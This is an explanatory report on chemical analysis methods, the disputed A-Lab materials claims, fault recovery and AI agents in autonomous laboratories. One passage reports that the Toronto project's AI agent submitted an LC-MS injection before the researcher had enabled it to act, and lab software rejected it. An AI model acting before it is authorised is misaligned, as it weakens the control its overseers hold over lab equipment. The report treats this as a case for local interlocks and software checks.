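Liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry (LC-MS) pumps a dissolved sample through a packed column, which the components leave at different times. A detector, usually one that measures absorbed ultraviolet light, records each component as a peak. The mass spectrometer then charges the molecules and measures their mass-to-charge ratio. An aspirin molecule has a mass of 180.04 atomic units and a glucose molecule 180.06, a difference that a precise instrument can detect but a basic one cannot. Even a perfect mass measurement cannot distinguish aspirin from caffeic acid, a compound in coffee, because both have the formula C<sub>9</sub>H<sub>8</sub>O<sub>4</sub> and differ only in how their atoms connect. The two would normally leave the column at different times and break into different fragments, but a chemist needs reference data to know which is which.

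An NMR spectrometer puts the sample in a strong magnetic field and measures the radio frequencies that certain nuclei absorb, most often those of hydrogen. The frequency depends on the neighbouring atoms, and the area of each signal depends on how many nuclei produce it. Aspirin gives a sharp signal from the three hydrogens of its acetyl group, which salicylic acid lacks. Caffeic acid has the same mass as aspirin but also lacks the acetyl group, so NMR easily distinguishes the two. However, NMR needs much more material than mass spectrometry, and the product's signals can hide those of a small impurity. Table salt contains no hydrogen, so it does not appear in a hydrogen spectrum. Mirror-image forms of a molecule give identical spectra in an ordinary solvent, although they may act very differently as medicines.

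Infrared spectroscopy quickly shows what kinds of bond a sample contains by measuring which frequencies of infrared light make them vibrate. Aspirin's new ester group absorbs strongly at about 1,750 cm⁻¹, but so do the ester groups of thousands of other compounds. The band suggests that the acetyl group has attached to something, but a chemist needs other evidence to identify what it attached to.

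X-ray diffraction (XRD) is the usual method for ceramics and battery materials, which exist only as solids. The atoms in a crystal repeat at regular spacings, so X-rays scatter strongly at particular angles. A powder produces a series of peaks. Their angles reveal the size and shape of the repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. Glassy material gives no sharp peaks, so a sample that is half glass can look fully crystalline. XRD also gives little direct information about composition, and crystals with different ingredients can produce nearly the same pattern.

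Combining two methods helps when they fail on different substances. If the intended product has a mass of 180.04 Da, caffeic acid would pass LC-MS every time, even if the same sample were run ten times, because it has the same mass. In their review, Xu and colleagues record repeat tests separately from confirmation by a different kind of physical measurement, and they don't count agreement with a computation as such confirmation.

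According to *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (2025), chemists rarely rely on one measurement, but autonomous laboratories often have a single technique built in. The system it describes judges each reaction by both mass spectrometry and NMR. Chen and Xu (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-driven autonomous laboratory for accelerating chemical discovery*, explain that the software looks up the expected masses in a table and checks whether the NMR spectrum has changed, then gives each test a pass or fail. This is a good way to pick out reactions worth pursuing, but a changed spectrum shows only that a reaction occurred, and working out the product's structure takes more analysis. Mistakes also occur with ordinary organic molecules. In *Author Correction*, Granda, Donina and colleagues (2019) corrected a *Nature* paper about a synthesis robot because they had misidentified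 one of the compounds.

### From peak areas to amounts

Knowing which compounds are present does not tell a chemist how much of each there is. Suppose a chromatogram shows a peak of area 80 for the product and 20 for the starting material. It is tempting to report 80% conversion, but the detector measures absorbed light, and here the product absorbs twice as strongly per mole. Dividing each area by its relative response gives:

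- product: 80 ÷ 2 = 40
- starting material: 20 ÷ 1 = 20
- product's share of the two: 40 ÷ (40 + 20) = 67%

If the starting material were the stronger absorber, the same peaks would mean 89%. An optimisation program comparing conditions for this one reaction would still rank them correctly, since the same correction applies each time. It could make serious errors when comparing different products, because a strongly absorbing product would appear to form in high yield.

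Even the corrected figure is only a share of what the detector recorded. If half of the starting material had turned into tar and stuck to the column, the peaks could still be 80% and 20% of the total.

A chemist has to calibrate the instrument to find the relative response. They weigh out a pure reference sample, dissolve it in a known volume, dilute it to several concentrations and inject each one. The slope of peak area against concentration then converts later areas into amounts. Any error in the reference carries over, so if it has picked up 5% water, every later result will be about 5% too high. The calibration also needs checking as lamps age and columns wear out. Nobody sells a pure reference for a compound that has never been made before, so a chemist must first make and purify some.

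NMR partly avoids this problem. Under suitable settings, equal numbers of hydrogen nuclei give equal areas whatever molecule they belong to, so a different, easily bought compound can serve as the standard. Say a student weighs 20.0 mg of aspirin crystals and 8.4 mg (0.050 mmol) of the standard 1,3,5-trimethoxybenzene into the same solution. She compares a three-hydrogen signal from each and finds that aspirin's is 1.8 times as large:

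- 0.050 mmol × 1.8 = 0.090 mmol of aspirin
- 0.090 mmol × 180 g/mol = 16.2 mg
- 16.2 mg ÷ 20.0 mg = 81% aspirin by mass

This would expose the damp crystals that inflated the yield in the earlier aspirin example. It still requires two accurate weighings, a fully dissolved sample, and a long enough pause between radio pulses for the nuclei to recover.

### How the A-Lab identified its powders

The best-known dispute over an automated identification concerns the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its robots mix and heat powders, and its software chooses recipes and interprets the results. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, a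 database of known and computed crystals. Of the 58 targets, 52 had no previously reported synthesis, as far as the team knew.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023; title as corrected) describes how the lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction (XRD). A shaker ground each cooled sample with a ceramic ball. A robot arm tipped the powder through a mesh onto a holder, flattened it with a plastic disc and loaded it for an eight-minute scan. A neural network then compared the resulting pattern with simulated patterns of candidate substances. The confidence score was in effect the share of 100 versions of the network, each with random parts switched off, that gave the most common answer.

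The software had no measured patterns for the targets, so the team simulated patterns from computed structures. Computed structures are about 4% too large on average, which shifts the peaks. Another model corrected the sizes and reduced the average volume error to 1.78%, according to the paper's supplement.

A second program checked the network's answer by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts the size of the crystal's repeating unit, the proportions of the substances and other quantities until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. The team had trained this program on only eight patterns, all from samples of one lithium manganese oxide, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. This was narrow preparation for targets that together contained 33 elements. When the automatic fit was poor, people analysed the pattern by hand.

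### What outside chemists objected to

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised objections on X within days. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that he also wrote to *Nature*, arguing that some of the calculated patterns looked nothing like the measured ones. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University in a full re-analysis. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 43 products, the 41 plus two that people had helped to make, and concluded that none was a new material.

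Their main objection concerned disorder. In a disordered crystal, two elements share a set of positions at random, as sodium and potassium can in a mixed salt, instead of each having its own. The Materials Project's computations require a definite atom in every position, so all the predicted structures were ordered. But similar atoms often mix in a furnace, and chemists already knew of disordered versions of many of the targets.

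Diffraction can distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one with the same composition, as the A-Lab's attempt to make the magnesium nickel oxide Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub> shows. The predicted ordered crystal should give an extra peak near 21.1°, but the measured pattern lacked it. The rest of the pattern matched a solid solution, a crystal in which magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix freely. The size of the repeating unit gives the proportions. It is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel oxide and 4.203 in the A-Lab's product, which is 26% of the way from the first value to the second and close to the 25% nickel in the recipe. The powder therefore had the intended composition, but it belonged to a series of mixed oxides that chemists had studied for years.

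X-ray diffraction could not show whether an oxide of lead, tin and antimony was a new, ordered crystal or a known, disordered one. Tin and antimony atoms differ by one electron and scatter X-rays almost equally, so the two crystals have nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues fitted the data with tin oxide and a disordered compound known since the 1980s, a relative of the pigment Naples yellow. Their fit does not prove that the ordered crystal was absent, but a pattern that known substances can explain is not evidence for a new one.

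Setting aside seven products in which the target made up less than half of the sample, the critics tallied the problems in the other 36:

| Problem | Products affected |
|---|---|
| Calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| Structure used in the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence of order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| Correctly identified, but already reported | 3 |

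Many products had more than one problem, and only a calcium iron phosphate had none. According to the A-Lab team's corrected supplement, mineralogists described that compound as a natural mineral in 2023, after the team had submitted its paper.

Leeman and colleagues did not have the raw data, so they traced the patterns from published figures. They acknowledge that others could improve on their fits. Their own identifications are therefore less certain than their case against the original ones. That case often depended on a large peak that the A-Lab's model did not account for.

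Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved in the work, told Chemistry World (2024) that she found the A-Lab's approach interesting and worth publishing, but pointed out that many of its supposedly different products had identical patterns. The software had treated a change in composition as a new compound because it did not account for one element substituting for another.

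### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. "We have no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement," he wrote, explaining that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do by itself. He also supplied further data, which VentureBeat describes as evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. This helped rebut the charge that the lab had made something else entirely, but not the objection about disorder, since ordered and disordered versions have the same ingredients.

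The formal correction came in January 2026, according to Dairaghi (2026), in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, say that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that they had included in the training data by mistake, leaving 40 reported successes among 57 targets. After re-analysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 and classed four as inconclusive from XRD alone. The success rate fell from 71% to 63%. (These are not the same 36 products as in the critics' tally.)

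The corrected paper also counts a target as made if the product is either the ordered or a partly disordered version. Under that definition, a synthesis can succeed despite the critics' most common objection, and much of the remaining disagreement is about the quality of the fits. The A-Lab team reports that, for each of the 36, only a model that includes the target fits the pattern satisfactorily, and *Nature*'s reviewers assessed this work. However, many samples contained prominent by-products, and the re-analysis improved the interpretation of the original scans without adding an independent measurement. The A-Lab probably made most of its targets with little human help, which is impressive for robots working with powders, but there is no longer evidence that it discovered new materials.

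A different type of measurement, elemental analysis in an electron microscope, did help with one of the failures. The recipe for a calcium chromium phosphate correctly specified 0.66 phosphorus atoms for each metal atom, but the product contained only 0.37, so about 44% of the phosphorus had evaporated in the furnace.

Novelty and disorder remain difficult to assess. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), which attempted to synthesize 34 database candidates, cites a later project that made 7 of 16 targets, six of which had apparently been reported before. It also warns that a compound missing from the standard crystal database may still be in the literature.

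### Software that interprets measurements

Ceder's group has since built software that can return more than one answer. In *Dara*, Fei, McDermott and colleagues (2025) describe a program that searches combinations of known substances, adding one at a time for as long as the fit improves enough, up to a default of five. It reports all the combinations that fit well and leaves the choice to an expert or a further measurement. This is a better design than forcing a single answer, because when two combinations fit equally well, a program that reports only one can be wrong without showing any uncertainty.

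Specialised neural networks already score highly on diffraction patterns. Fei and colleagues cite a network from Oviedo's group that classified crystals by symmetry with 89% accuracy, and one from Lee's group that identified the substances in complex mixtures almost perfectly and their proportions with 86% accuracy. Lee's network trained on more than 1.7 million synthetic patterns, but these covered only 170 compounds. CPICANN, from Zhang's group, reached 98.5% on single substances when it also received the list of elements. It scored 80% on experimental scans, still well above conventional software. The drop is probably in part because real powders contain strained crystals, impurities and grains that are not randomly oriented.

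General-purpose multimodal models take images as well as text, so they can work with a wider range of data, as VibeSyn did with its pictures of silica plates. But one successful purification provides little evidence about how often such a model would misread a plate.

### Preparing a valid sample

In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), 8 of 24 ceramic samples bonded so strongly to their crucibles that the team could not measure them. Software analysed the patterns from the other 16, and experts then checked whether the target was present.

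A sample can reach the instrument and still give misleading results. Pressing a powder flat may align plate-shaped crystals, making some diffraction peaks too tall. If a chemist takes liquid from above a settled solid, LC-MS shows only what dissolved. Residue from the previous sample can add an extra peak. Software may flag an anomaly in each case, but a person or machine has to remount the powder, stir the vial or wash the needle to improve the next measurement.

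The A-Lab automates much of this preparation for one type of sample. Its robots grind, mount and scan powders without help, although people still clean the used sample holders when the clean ones run out. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the team had to attach a fake finger to one commercial machine so that the robots could start it. Adding a second measurement method requires more preparation. For example, to check a powder's composition after an ambiguous scan, someone has to recover part of the same sample, mount it for an electron microscope and measure a representative spot.

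## Watching a reaction and recovering from faults

A reaction in progress keeps changing, whereas a finished powder usually stays the same long enough to measure twice. A chemist running a reaction therefore has to notice a problem while there is still time to act. She may hear that the stirrer has stopped, smell solvent from a loose joint or see that a bottle is nearly empty. A machine detects only what its sensors can register, and it also needs a suitable response to each signal.

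| Change | Possible sensor | Immediate response | What remains to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature rises too far | Probe in the flask | Cut the heater | Find the cause |
| A solid blocks a tube | Pressure sensor at the pump | Stop the pump | Flush or replace the tube |
| A joint leaks | Pressure sensor, liquid detector in a tray | Close the valves | Tighten or replace the joint |
| A reagent bottle runs out | Balance under the bottle | Pause before the next addition | Refill the bottle |
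| The mixture changes colour | Camera or optical probe | Often none | Decide what the colour means |
| Solid appears | Camera or cloudiness probe | Keep stirring | Decide whether it is product or a problem |

Most of the immediate responses are simple enough for a switch to carry out. The remaining work requires physical handling in the first four cases and chemical judgement in the last two.

### Control loops and interlocks

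A control loop measures a quantity, compares it with a target and adjusts something to close the gap, over and over. For a heater, the simplest rule is:

heater power = gain × (target temperature − measured temperature)

A controller with a gain of 20 W per °C supplies 200 W to a flask 10 °C below its target and 20 W to one 1 °C below. If the flask loses 40 W to the room, it settles 2 °C below the target, where the power matches the loss. Practical controllers therefore add a term that grows as long as the gap persists. Many also add a term that depends on how fast the temperature is changing, which limits overshoot. Overshoot is common because a hot plate keeps giving off heat after the controller cuts its power.

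The loop has to run faster than the process it controls. Warming 100 g of water by 1 °C takes 418 J, so a heater that delivers 400 W warms it by almost 1 °C every second. An ordinary temperature controller can easily keep up, but a language model may not. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) timed two vision-language models, which answer questions about images, at about 2 to 13 seconds per answer. In 13 seconds the water would warm by more than 12 °C. The delay is riskier with a reaction that gives out heat, since such a reaction usually speeds up as it warms.

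Faster models will narrow this gap, but a remote model also needs a working connection to the equipment. *Autonomous Synthesis of Nanoparticles with Target Scattering Patterns* describes ScatterLab, a system that makes nanoparticles and measures them with X-rays. Its pumps sometimes failed to respond because of command-queue errors or brief Wi-Fi outages. If a heater relied on a remote model to switch it off, losing the connection would leave it on until the connection returned.

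Fast safety responses belong in local controllers and interlocks. An interlock blocks or stops an action when a condition is not met. For example, a thermal switch can cut the heater at a fixed temperature, regardless of the controller's output. Engineers often wire the switch separately so that a single fault cannot disable both it and the controller. They also have to choose a safe state for each device, because cutting all the power might stop the cooling water along with the heater.

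In the University of Toronto's dye project, an AI agent chose which sample to inject next into an LC-MS instrument, a decision that can take minutes without harm. Laboratory software checked each request against a list of approved methods and the instrument's state, and the agent had no control over the safety interlocks. In the first 52 minutes, the software rejected 12 requests, including an injection that the agent submitted before the researcher had enabled it to act.

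The limits on the campaign were easier to get around. Liu and colleagues report that the researcher decided to raise the injection limit from 20 to 30, found that the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, and wrote the new number directly into the database. The change was harmless in this case, but it bypassed the approval step. This is a good reason to keep the most important limits in hardware, where changing a database has no effect.

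### How small failure rates add up

Long syntheses need very reliable operations. If each operation succeeds with probability *p*, and the operations are independent, all *n* of them succeed with probability *pⁿ*. At a success rate of 99.5%:

- 40 operations: 0.995⁴⁰ = 82%
- 160 operations: 0.995¹⁶⁰ = 45%

A machine that fails once in 200 operations would thus spoil more than half of its 160-operation runs. If the system can repair four out of five faults without human help, only one operation in 1,000 causes a lasting failure, and the chance of completing a run rises to 0.999¹⁶⁰, or 85%. Making the hardware five times as reliable would have the same effect, but adding a way to recover is often cheaper.

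The calculation assumes that faults are independent, but laboratory faults often share a cause. A crooked rack puts every vial out of place, and a blocked tube spoils every later delivery through it. Suppose a robot works perfectly on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth it is misaligned and fails in 5% of its operations. Its average failure rate is still 0.5%. With one 160-operation run a day, about 90% of runs finish without a fault, but a run on a bad day has eight faults on average.

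Repairing faults would help this robot much less. If it fixed four in five faults, again assuming each repair succeeds or fails independently, its share of completed runs would rise only from 90% to 92%. In practice the gain could be smaller, because whatever makes one repair fail will probably make the next one fail too. Checking the alignment each morning would help far more.

In the calculation, a fault also counts as repaired only if the system detects it. A stalled pump usually triggers an alarm, but a pipette that delivers too little may not. The run then finishes on schedule with a wrong result.

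### Jams and spills at the A-Lab

The A-Lab in Berkeley, whose identifications other chemists disputed, has also had mechanical trouble. Sisson describes racks that jam, samples that spill and starting materials that run out overnight. The robots cannot always reset themselves, so work stops and a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message. The student can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

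*AlabOS* (2024) describes workflow software developed for the A-Lab. When a robot arm fails to pick up a sample, for example, or the surroundings get too warm, the software alerts the operator with a message and a short list of options. The operator follows the instructions in the message and selects an option, which determines how the program continues. Clear messages let people with little knowledge of the system handle many of the alerts, so the developers do not have to do all the maintenance.

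An intervention is an occasion on which a person must step in to keep an automated run going. Some interventions require only information and a decision. If the camera shows that a gripper has closed just beside a crucible, a student can probably tell it remotely to try again. Spilled powder and empty containers are physical constraints. Unless a robot can clean up the powder or refill the containers, the run has to wait for someone to go into the lab, even though the work may take little skill.

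A cheap device can sometimes permanently replace a human intervention. The A-Lab team rigged up a fake finger to press a machine's start button, which a person would otherwise have had to do for every run. The machine had been built for human operators, which is a common problem in laboratories and often much easier to solve than a spill.

### LIRA: checking where a robot put things

*Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (Zhou, Veeramani and colleagues, 2025) reports that most robots in these laboratories work in an open loop. The robot moves a rack to a programmed position and continues without checking that the rack is there. If the rack is a few millimetres out of place, an instrument's needle may miss the vial or break. LIRA, developed at the University of Liverpool, closes the loop by checking the rack's position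 with a camera.

After the robot puts down a rack, a camera on its arm photographs it. A vision-language model then judges whether the rack is in place, which way it is displaced and whether the robot can correct it. If the rack has shifted in a straight line, the robot pushes it slightly and takes another picture, repeating until the rack is in place. If the rack has rotated, the workflow pauses for a person.

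Zhou and colleagues trained the model on 540 pictures, including many of racks that people had deliberately put in the wrong place. Training raised the model's average accuracy across the three judgements from 42.9% to 97.9%. A conventional image classifier trained on the same pictures reached 86.3%. People then moved racks and plates by hand in a further 200 tests, and LIRA was correct in 195 tests. Three of the five errors involved the NMR rack, which stood against a cluttered background.

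LIRA cut the arm's work in one cycle from 1,367 to 873 seconds, even with 11 inspections. It saved time by locating each workstation with a camera and a printed marker, which takes 5 seconds, instead of by touch, which took about 53 seconds.

In an endurance test, the robot carried racks and vials between two stations for eight hours and completed all 600 pickups and insertions. A robot with a true success rate of 99.5% would complete 600 operations without a failure only about 5% of the time, so the true rate for this task is probably higher. The result is strong evidence that the robot can move racks and vials reliably, but not evidence that it can filter a sticky solid.

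There is less evidence about recovery. No rack slipped out of place by itself when the team tested the full workflow, so LIRA corrected only errors that people had created. Its success with real faults would depend on their type. If LIRA correctly assessed 97.5% of misplaced racks but could not repair the quarter that had rotated, it could repair at most 0.975 × 0.75, or 73%, a little short of the four in five assumed earlier. The spaces inside the LC-MS and NMR instruments are too tight for the robot to correct a misplaced rack, so LIRA can only report the error there.

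### Chemist Eye: monitoring the room

Chemist Eye, from the same group, monitors the whole laboratory. It uses colour and depth cameras to check for people who are not wearing lab coats or may have collapsed, and infrared cameras to check for hot spots. It can play a spoken warning, alert staff through Slack and move away mobile robots, whose lithium batteries could make a fire worse.

The system detects a possible fire with a simple temperature threshold, set at 55 °C for the tests. It uses the vision-language model only afterwards, to decide from a map where the robots should go. This is sensible because a slow or mistaken answer from the model cannot prevent the alarm.

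Munguia-Galeano and colleagues tested the system in simulation, using recordings from their laboratory. The better of two models recognised missing lab coats with 97.5% accuracy and possible accidents with 97%. Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the questions, dropping to 50% when the team asked the same model a single long question about whether a person was lying, kneeling, sitting or crouching. Asking several short questions worked best but took 6.7 seconds.

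The models were much worse at deciding where to send the robots. The reported 95% success rate covers only the better results from trials in which other software had already removed every unsafe position from the list. Across both models, both map styles and both kinds of emergency, 63 of 80 trials (79%) succeeded with the filtered list, compared with 30 of 80 (38%) with no list. Some of the failures would have sent a robot towards the fire.

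Most of the safety therefore came from the filter, which uses ordinary geometry. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that these models can't yet be trusted to make safety decisions autonomously but show promise for alerting people. Both models were small even by 2025 standards, and current models would probably read the map better. But a fixed rule that keeps robots away from a fire would still be faster and easier to test.

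### Google's model of the bench

Software that tracks the state of the bench can predict many faults before anything moves. For example, it can reject an instruction for a liquid handler to draw from an empty well or put a tip through a closed lid. In October 2026, Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* announced a system built on this idea. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called VERID, in detail.

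VERID maintains a digital twin, a continually updated model of the bench that includes the volume in every well, the supply of pipette tips and the position of every lid. An AI agent, here running a version of Gemini 4 Argon, writes a block of instructions. VERID runs the block on a copy of the current twin and sends the instructions to the robot only if the block passes. In one test, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. VERID rejected the move because the tips spanned at least 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. The agent then mixed the liquid with seven tips and took its samples in two groups of four.

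The twin also makes recovery easier because it persists after a fault. When communication failed partway through a run with four dyes, the system resumed without repeating the first three. In another run, an instrument error occurred after pipetting had finished. The agent moved the plate out of the reader, recalibrated the empty chamber and completed the measurement on the same samples.

VERID missed faults that its model of the bench did not include. In one task, each of 11 serial dilutions should have halved the concentration of a dye. The simulation passed and the robot carried out the instructions, but for three of the four dyes, each step diluted the liquid by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. At a factor of 1.5, 11 steps would dilute the dye 86-fold instead of the intended 2,048-fold.

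The agent noticed the discrepancy in the measurements and suggested poor mixing as the cause. A person then watched video from the side and found the full explanation: dense dye lay at the bottom of the wells, and some tips were blocked because they pressed against the floor. With the tips raised by 1.5 mm and better mixing, each step diluted the liquid by a factor of 1.92 to 1.99.

The seven-tip solution to the trough problem also caused a fault. Mixing left a film of concentrated dye inside the seven tips, which later washed out and added about 41% to a 12 µL delivery. The eighth tip stayed dry and delivered the right amount, so its well looked 28% too weak by comparison. This time the agent found the cause itself by repeating the experiment with the first tip dry. The apparent error moved from the eighth channel to the first, which showed that the eighth channel worked properly and the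 wet tips had caused the error. A fixed error message could not have provided this diagnosis.

All the tests in the VERID paper used water and food colouring, not hot mixtures, air-sensitive compounds or sticky powders. A twin that tracks those would need to model much more than volumes and positions. According to a Chinese-language news report, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), Google calls the system a research prototype, and researchers still have to check its plans and supervise the robot. The report also describes a screen of protein binders in which the system wrongly concluded that it had found a better molecule. A control experiment exposed the mistake, which checks of the bench could not have caught.

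### Which figures reveal human labour

Papers on autonomous laboratories report performance in different ways, and some of the most impressive figures give little indication of how much work people did.

Unattended hours measure how long a system ran without help, but not the work people did before and after. In the Toronto project, the longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours 27 minutes. In that time, the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results, saving a chemist an evening's work. But people had already prepared the whole plate by hand, and someone may also have been watching without sending messages.

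ScatterLab is described as autonomous, but five experimentalists monitored it during a four-day session at a synchrotron, a large facility that produces intense X-rays. That is up to 20 person-days of supervision. One operator continuously followed the live data because bubbles sometimes entered the measuring tube and samples sometimes missed the beam. The conditions were unusually demanding, and three of the five people had never worked at a synchrotron, so a routine run in their own laboratory would probably need fewer people.

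Interventions per run are more informative, provided that the laboratory counts remote repairs and says how long each one took. A two-minute login and a three-hour cleanup each count as one intervention. The figure also leaves out planned work, such as filling bottles and washing glassware, which can be larger than all the emergencies together. Consider two imaginary laboratories that each attempt 100 experiments:

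| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation and cleaning | 4 hours | 20 hours |
| Interventions | 12, of 10 minutes each | None |
| Valid experiments | 80 | 95 |
| Human time per valid experiment | 4.5 minutes | 12.6 minutes |

Laboratory B could advertise a run with no interventions, but it uses almost three times as much human time for each valid result.

Measuring the share of attempts that give valid experiments can reveal silent faults that counting unattended hours does not. Google's first dilution series, for example, would count as a completed run but not a valid one. Toronto obtained usable data from 26 of its 28 wells. Its agent correctly flagged the other two as possible failed transfers but could not prepare those samples again. A high share of valid experiments can still hide human labour if people replace spoiled samples without reporting it.

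Validity also differs from chemical success. At the A-Lab, only 30% of 353 recipes produced their targets, but this figure does not measure the robots' reliability. Szymanski and colleagues report one kind of human help separately. They reground some failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, which produced two more targets and raised the success rate from 63% to 67%. By contrast, the headline figure of 17 days of continuous operation does not show how often someone had to free a jammed rack.

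Xu and colleagues recommend reporting actions, valid experiments, campaigns and confirmed claims separately, because a single acceleration factor combines them. A log of the time, cause and length of each human intervention would also be useful. Laboratories that run AlabOS should already have part of this log, since an operator must acknowledge every alert.

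## Automated synthesis machines and the AI agents that run them

A log of interventions records how often people had to help a machine, but not who decided what the machine should do. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) reports that AlabOS, the workflow software behind the A-Lab, has coordinated the synthesis of more than 3,500 samples. AlabOS has no AI assistant, and scientists write its workflows in Python. A laboratory can therefore be highly automated with hardly any autonomy. The reverse also occurs in laboratories where an AI system makes the decisions and a student does the pipetting.

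### Who is in control

Suppose a chemist wants a better yield from a reaction and has a pipetting robot. Four questions show how much of the work she has handed over:

| Question | Scripted liquid handler | Self-driving laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Chemist | Chemist |
| Who chooses the next experiment? | Chemist, who lists them all in advance | Software, from the latest results |
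| Who carries out the steps and recovers from faults? | The machine carries them out, and a person deals with faults | The machine carries them out, software deals with the faults its designers expected, and a person deals with the rest |
| Who accepts the result? | Chemist | Software accepts each measurement, and a chemist accepts the final conclusion |

The main difference is that a self-driving laboratory uses its results to choose later reactions, while a scripted robot follows a fixed list. If a chemist scripts 96 reactions, the robot will run all of them even if the first ten show that one solvent doesn't work. A self-driving laboratory can drop that solvent and try something else. But it also depends more on each measurement, because a false reading can distort every later choice as well as spoil the data for one well.

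The software that chooses which experiments to run does not have to be a language model. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026) describes a 2025 hackathon where a team asked an agent to "optimize the mobile liquid handler accuracy in 60 trials". On its own, the agent set up a campaign that a person would otherwise have scripted, with six settings to tune, including pipetting speeds and delay times. However, a conventional optimisation program guided the choice of trials, and the robot ran workflows that people had already defined.

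*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review, sorts systems into levels of autonomy. To reach the third level, a system must carry out physical work and let the results change how it recovers, how it interprets the data or when it stops. People can watch and have an emergency stop available without lowering the level, but requiring someone to approve each routine run does lower it. This is a reasonable test of who is in control but a poor guide to how much physical work people do, because approving a run takes one click, while restocking the robot may take an hour.

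### Reactions in plates

Synthesis machines use three main kinds of vessel: plates, tubes and flasks. A plate is a flat block with a grid of small wells, often 8 rows of 12. A chemist first dissolves each reagent, puts the solutions and boxes of clean pipette tips on the deck of a liquid-handling robot, and tells the software where everything is. For each transfer, the robot picks up a tip, draws up the programmed volume, dispenses it into a well and discards the tip. If each of 96 reactions needs four liquids, the robot makes 384 transfers.

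Next, a person or another machine seals the plate and puts it on a heated shaker. When the reactions have run long enough, the robot takes a little liquid from each well, dilutes it and passes it to an instrument such as an LC-MS.

Plate-based synthesis machines are reliable because they reduce almost every task to moving a measured volume of solution. They cannot use reagents that do not dissolve or solvents that attack the plate. All the wells on an ordinary heating block share one temperature, so testing five temperatures takes five runs. The product usually stays in the well and is not isolated.

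### Reactions in tubes

In flow chemistry, the reaction takes place in a long, narrow tube. Pumps push two or more solutions at steady rates into a junction, where they mix. The mixture then reacts as it travels through a heated coil. Further along, another junction can add a liquid that stops the reaction, and a membrane can separate a watery layer from an oily one. The product leaves the far end in a continuous stream.

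The time the mixture spends in the coil is:

residence time = coil volume ÷ total flow rate

With a 10 mL coil and two pumps that each deliver 0.5 mL per minute, the residence time is 10 minutes. To try 5 minutes, the software doubles both flow rates, and nobody has to touch the equipment. Temperature is also easy to control. A tube 1 mm wide has about 4,000 square metres of wall for each cubic metre of liquid, compared with 60 for a round flask 10 cm across, so heat passes in and out quickly.

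However, everything must stay liquid, because crystals that would settle harmlessly in a flask can block the tube and stop the whole process. Slow reactions are also awkward, since a 24-hour reaction at the flow rate above would require a coil holding 1.44 litres.

In *A robotic platform for flow synthesis of organic compounds informed by AI planning* (2019), Coley and colleagues connected a flow system to planning software. The software, trained on millions of published reactions, proposed routes to the target molecules. A robotic arm then assembled the reactor and separator modules for each route, and the platform made 15 drugs or drug-like molecules, including aspirin.

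A proposed route left out many details that a flow system needs, such as suitable residence times and concentrations that keep everything dissolved. Chemists worked out these details and saved them in reusable recipe files, which the platform carried out. The project automated much of the planning and execution, but not this step between them. Language models later took over a large part of that work.

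### Reactions in flasks

The Chemputer, from Leroy Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow, uses standard chemists' vessels, namely a flask, a filter, a separator and an evaporator. A backbone of pumps and valves can move liquid between any two of them. Steiner, Wolf and colleagues introduced it in 2019, in *Organic synthesis in a modular robotic system driven by a chemical programming language*. In 2020 Mehr, Craven and colleagues added software that reads published procedures, in *A universal system for digitization and automatic execution of the chemical synthesis literature*.

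A written procedure becomes machine commands in four steps:

1. Software turns each sentence into standard operations, such as add, heat, filter or evaporate, with the amounts and times.
2. A chemist reads the result and corrects it in ordinary language.
3. A compiler, a program that translates instructions into a simpler form, combines the operations with a map of the machine. The map records which bottles, pumps, valves and vessels are connected.
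4. The compiler finds a path through the map for each operation and writes the pump, valve and heater commands.

For example, suppose a step in the procedure is to add 50 mL of water to a flask, and the machine has a 10 mL syringe pump. The pump needs five strokes. For each stroke, the valve turns to the water bottle, the pump draws, the valve turns to the flask and the pump pushes, so the step becomes 20 commands. "Heat to 50 °C for 15 minutes" is also easy to compile, but "Heat until the solid dissolves" is easy only if the machine has a sensor that can detect when that has happened. If the procedure includes a filtration but the map contains no filter, the compiler can't produce a working program.

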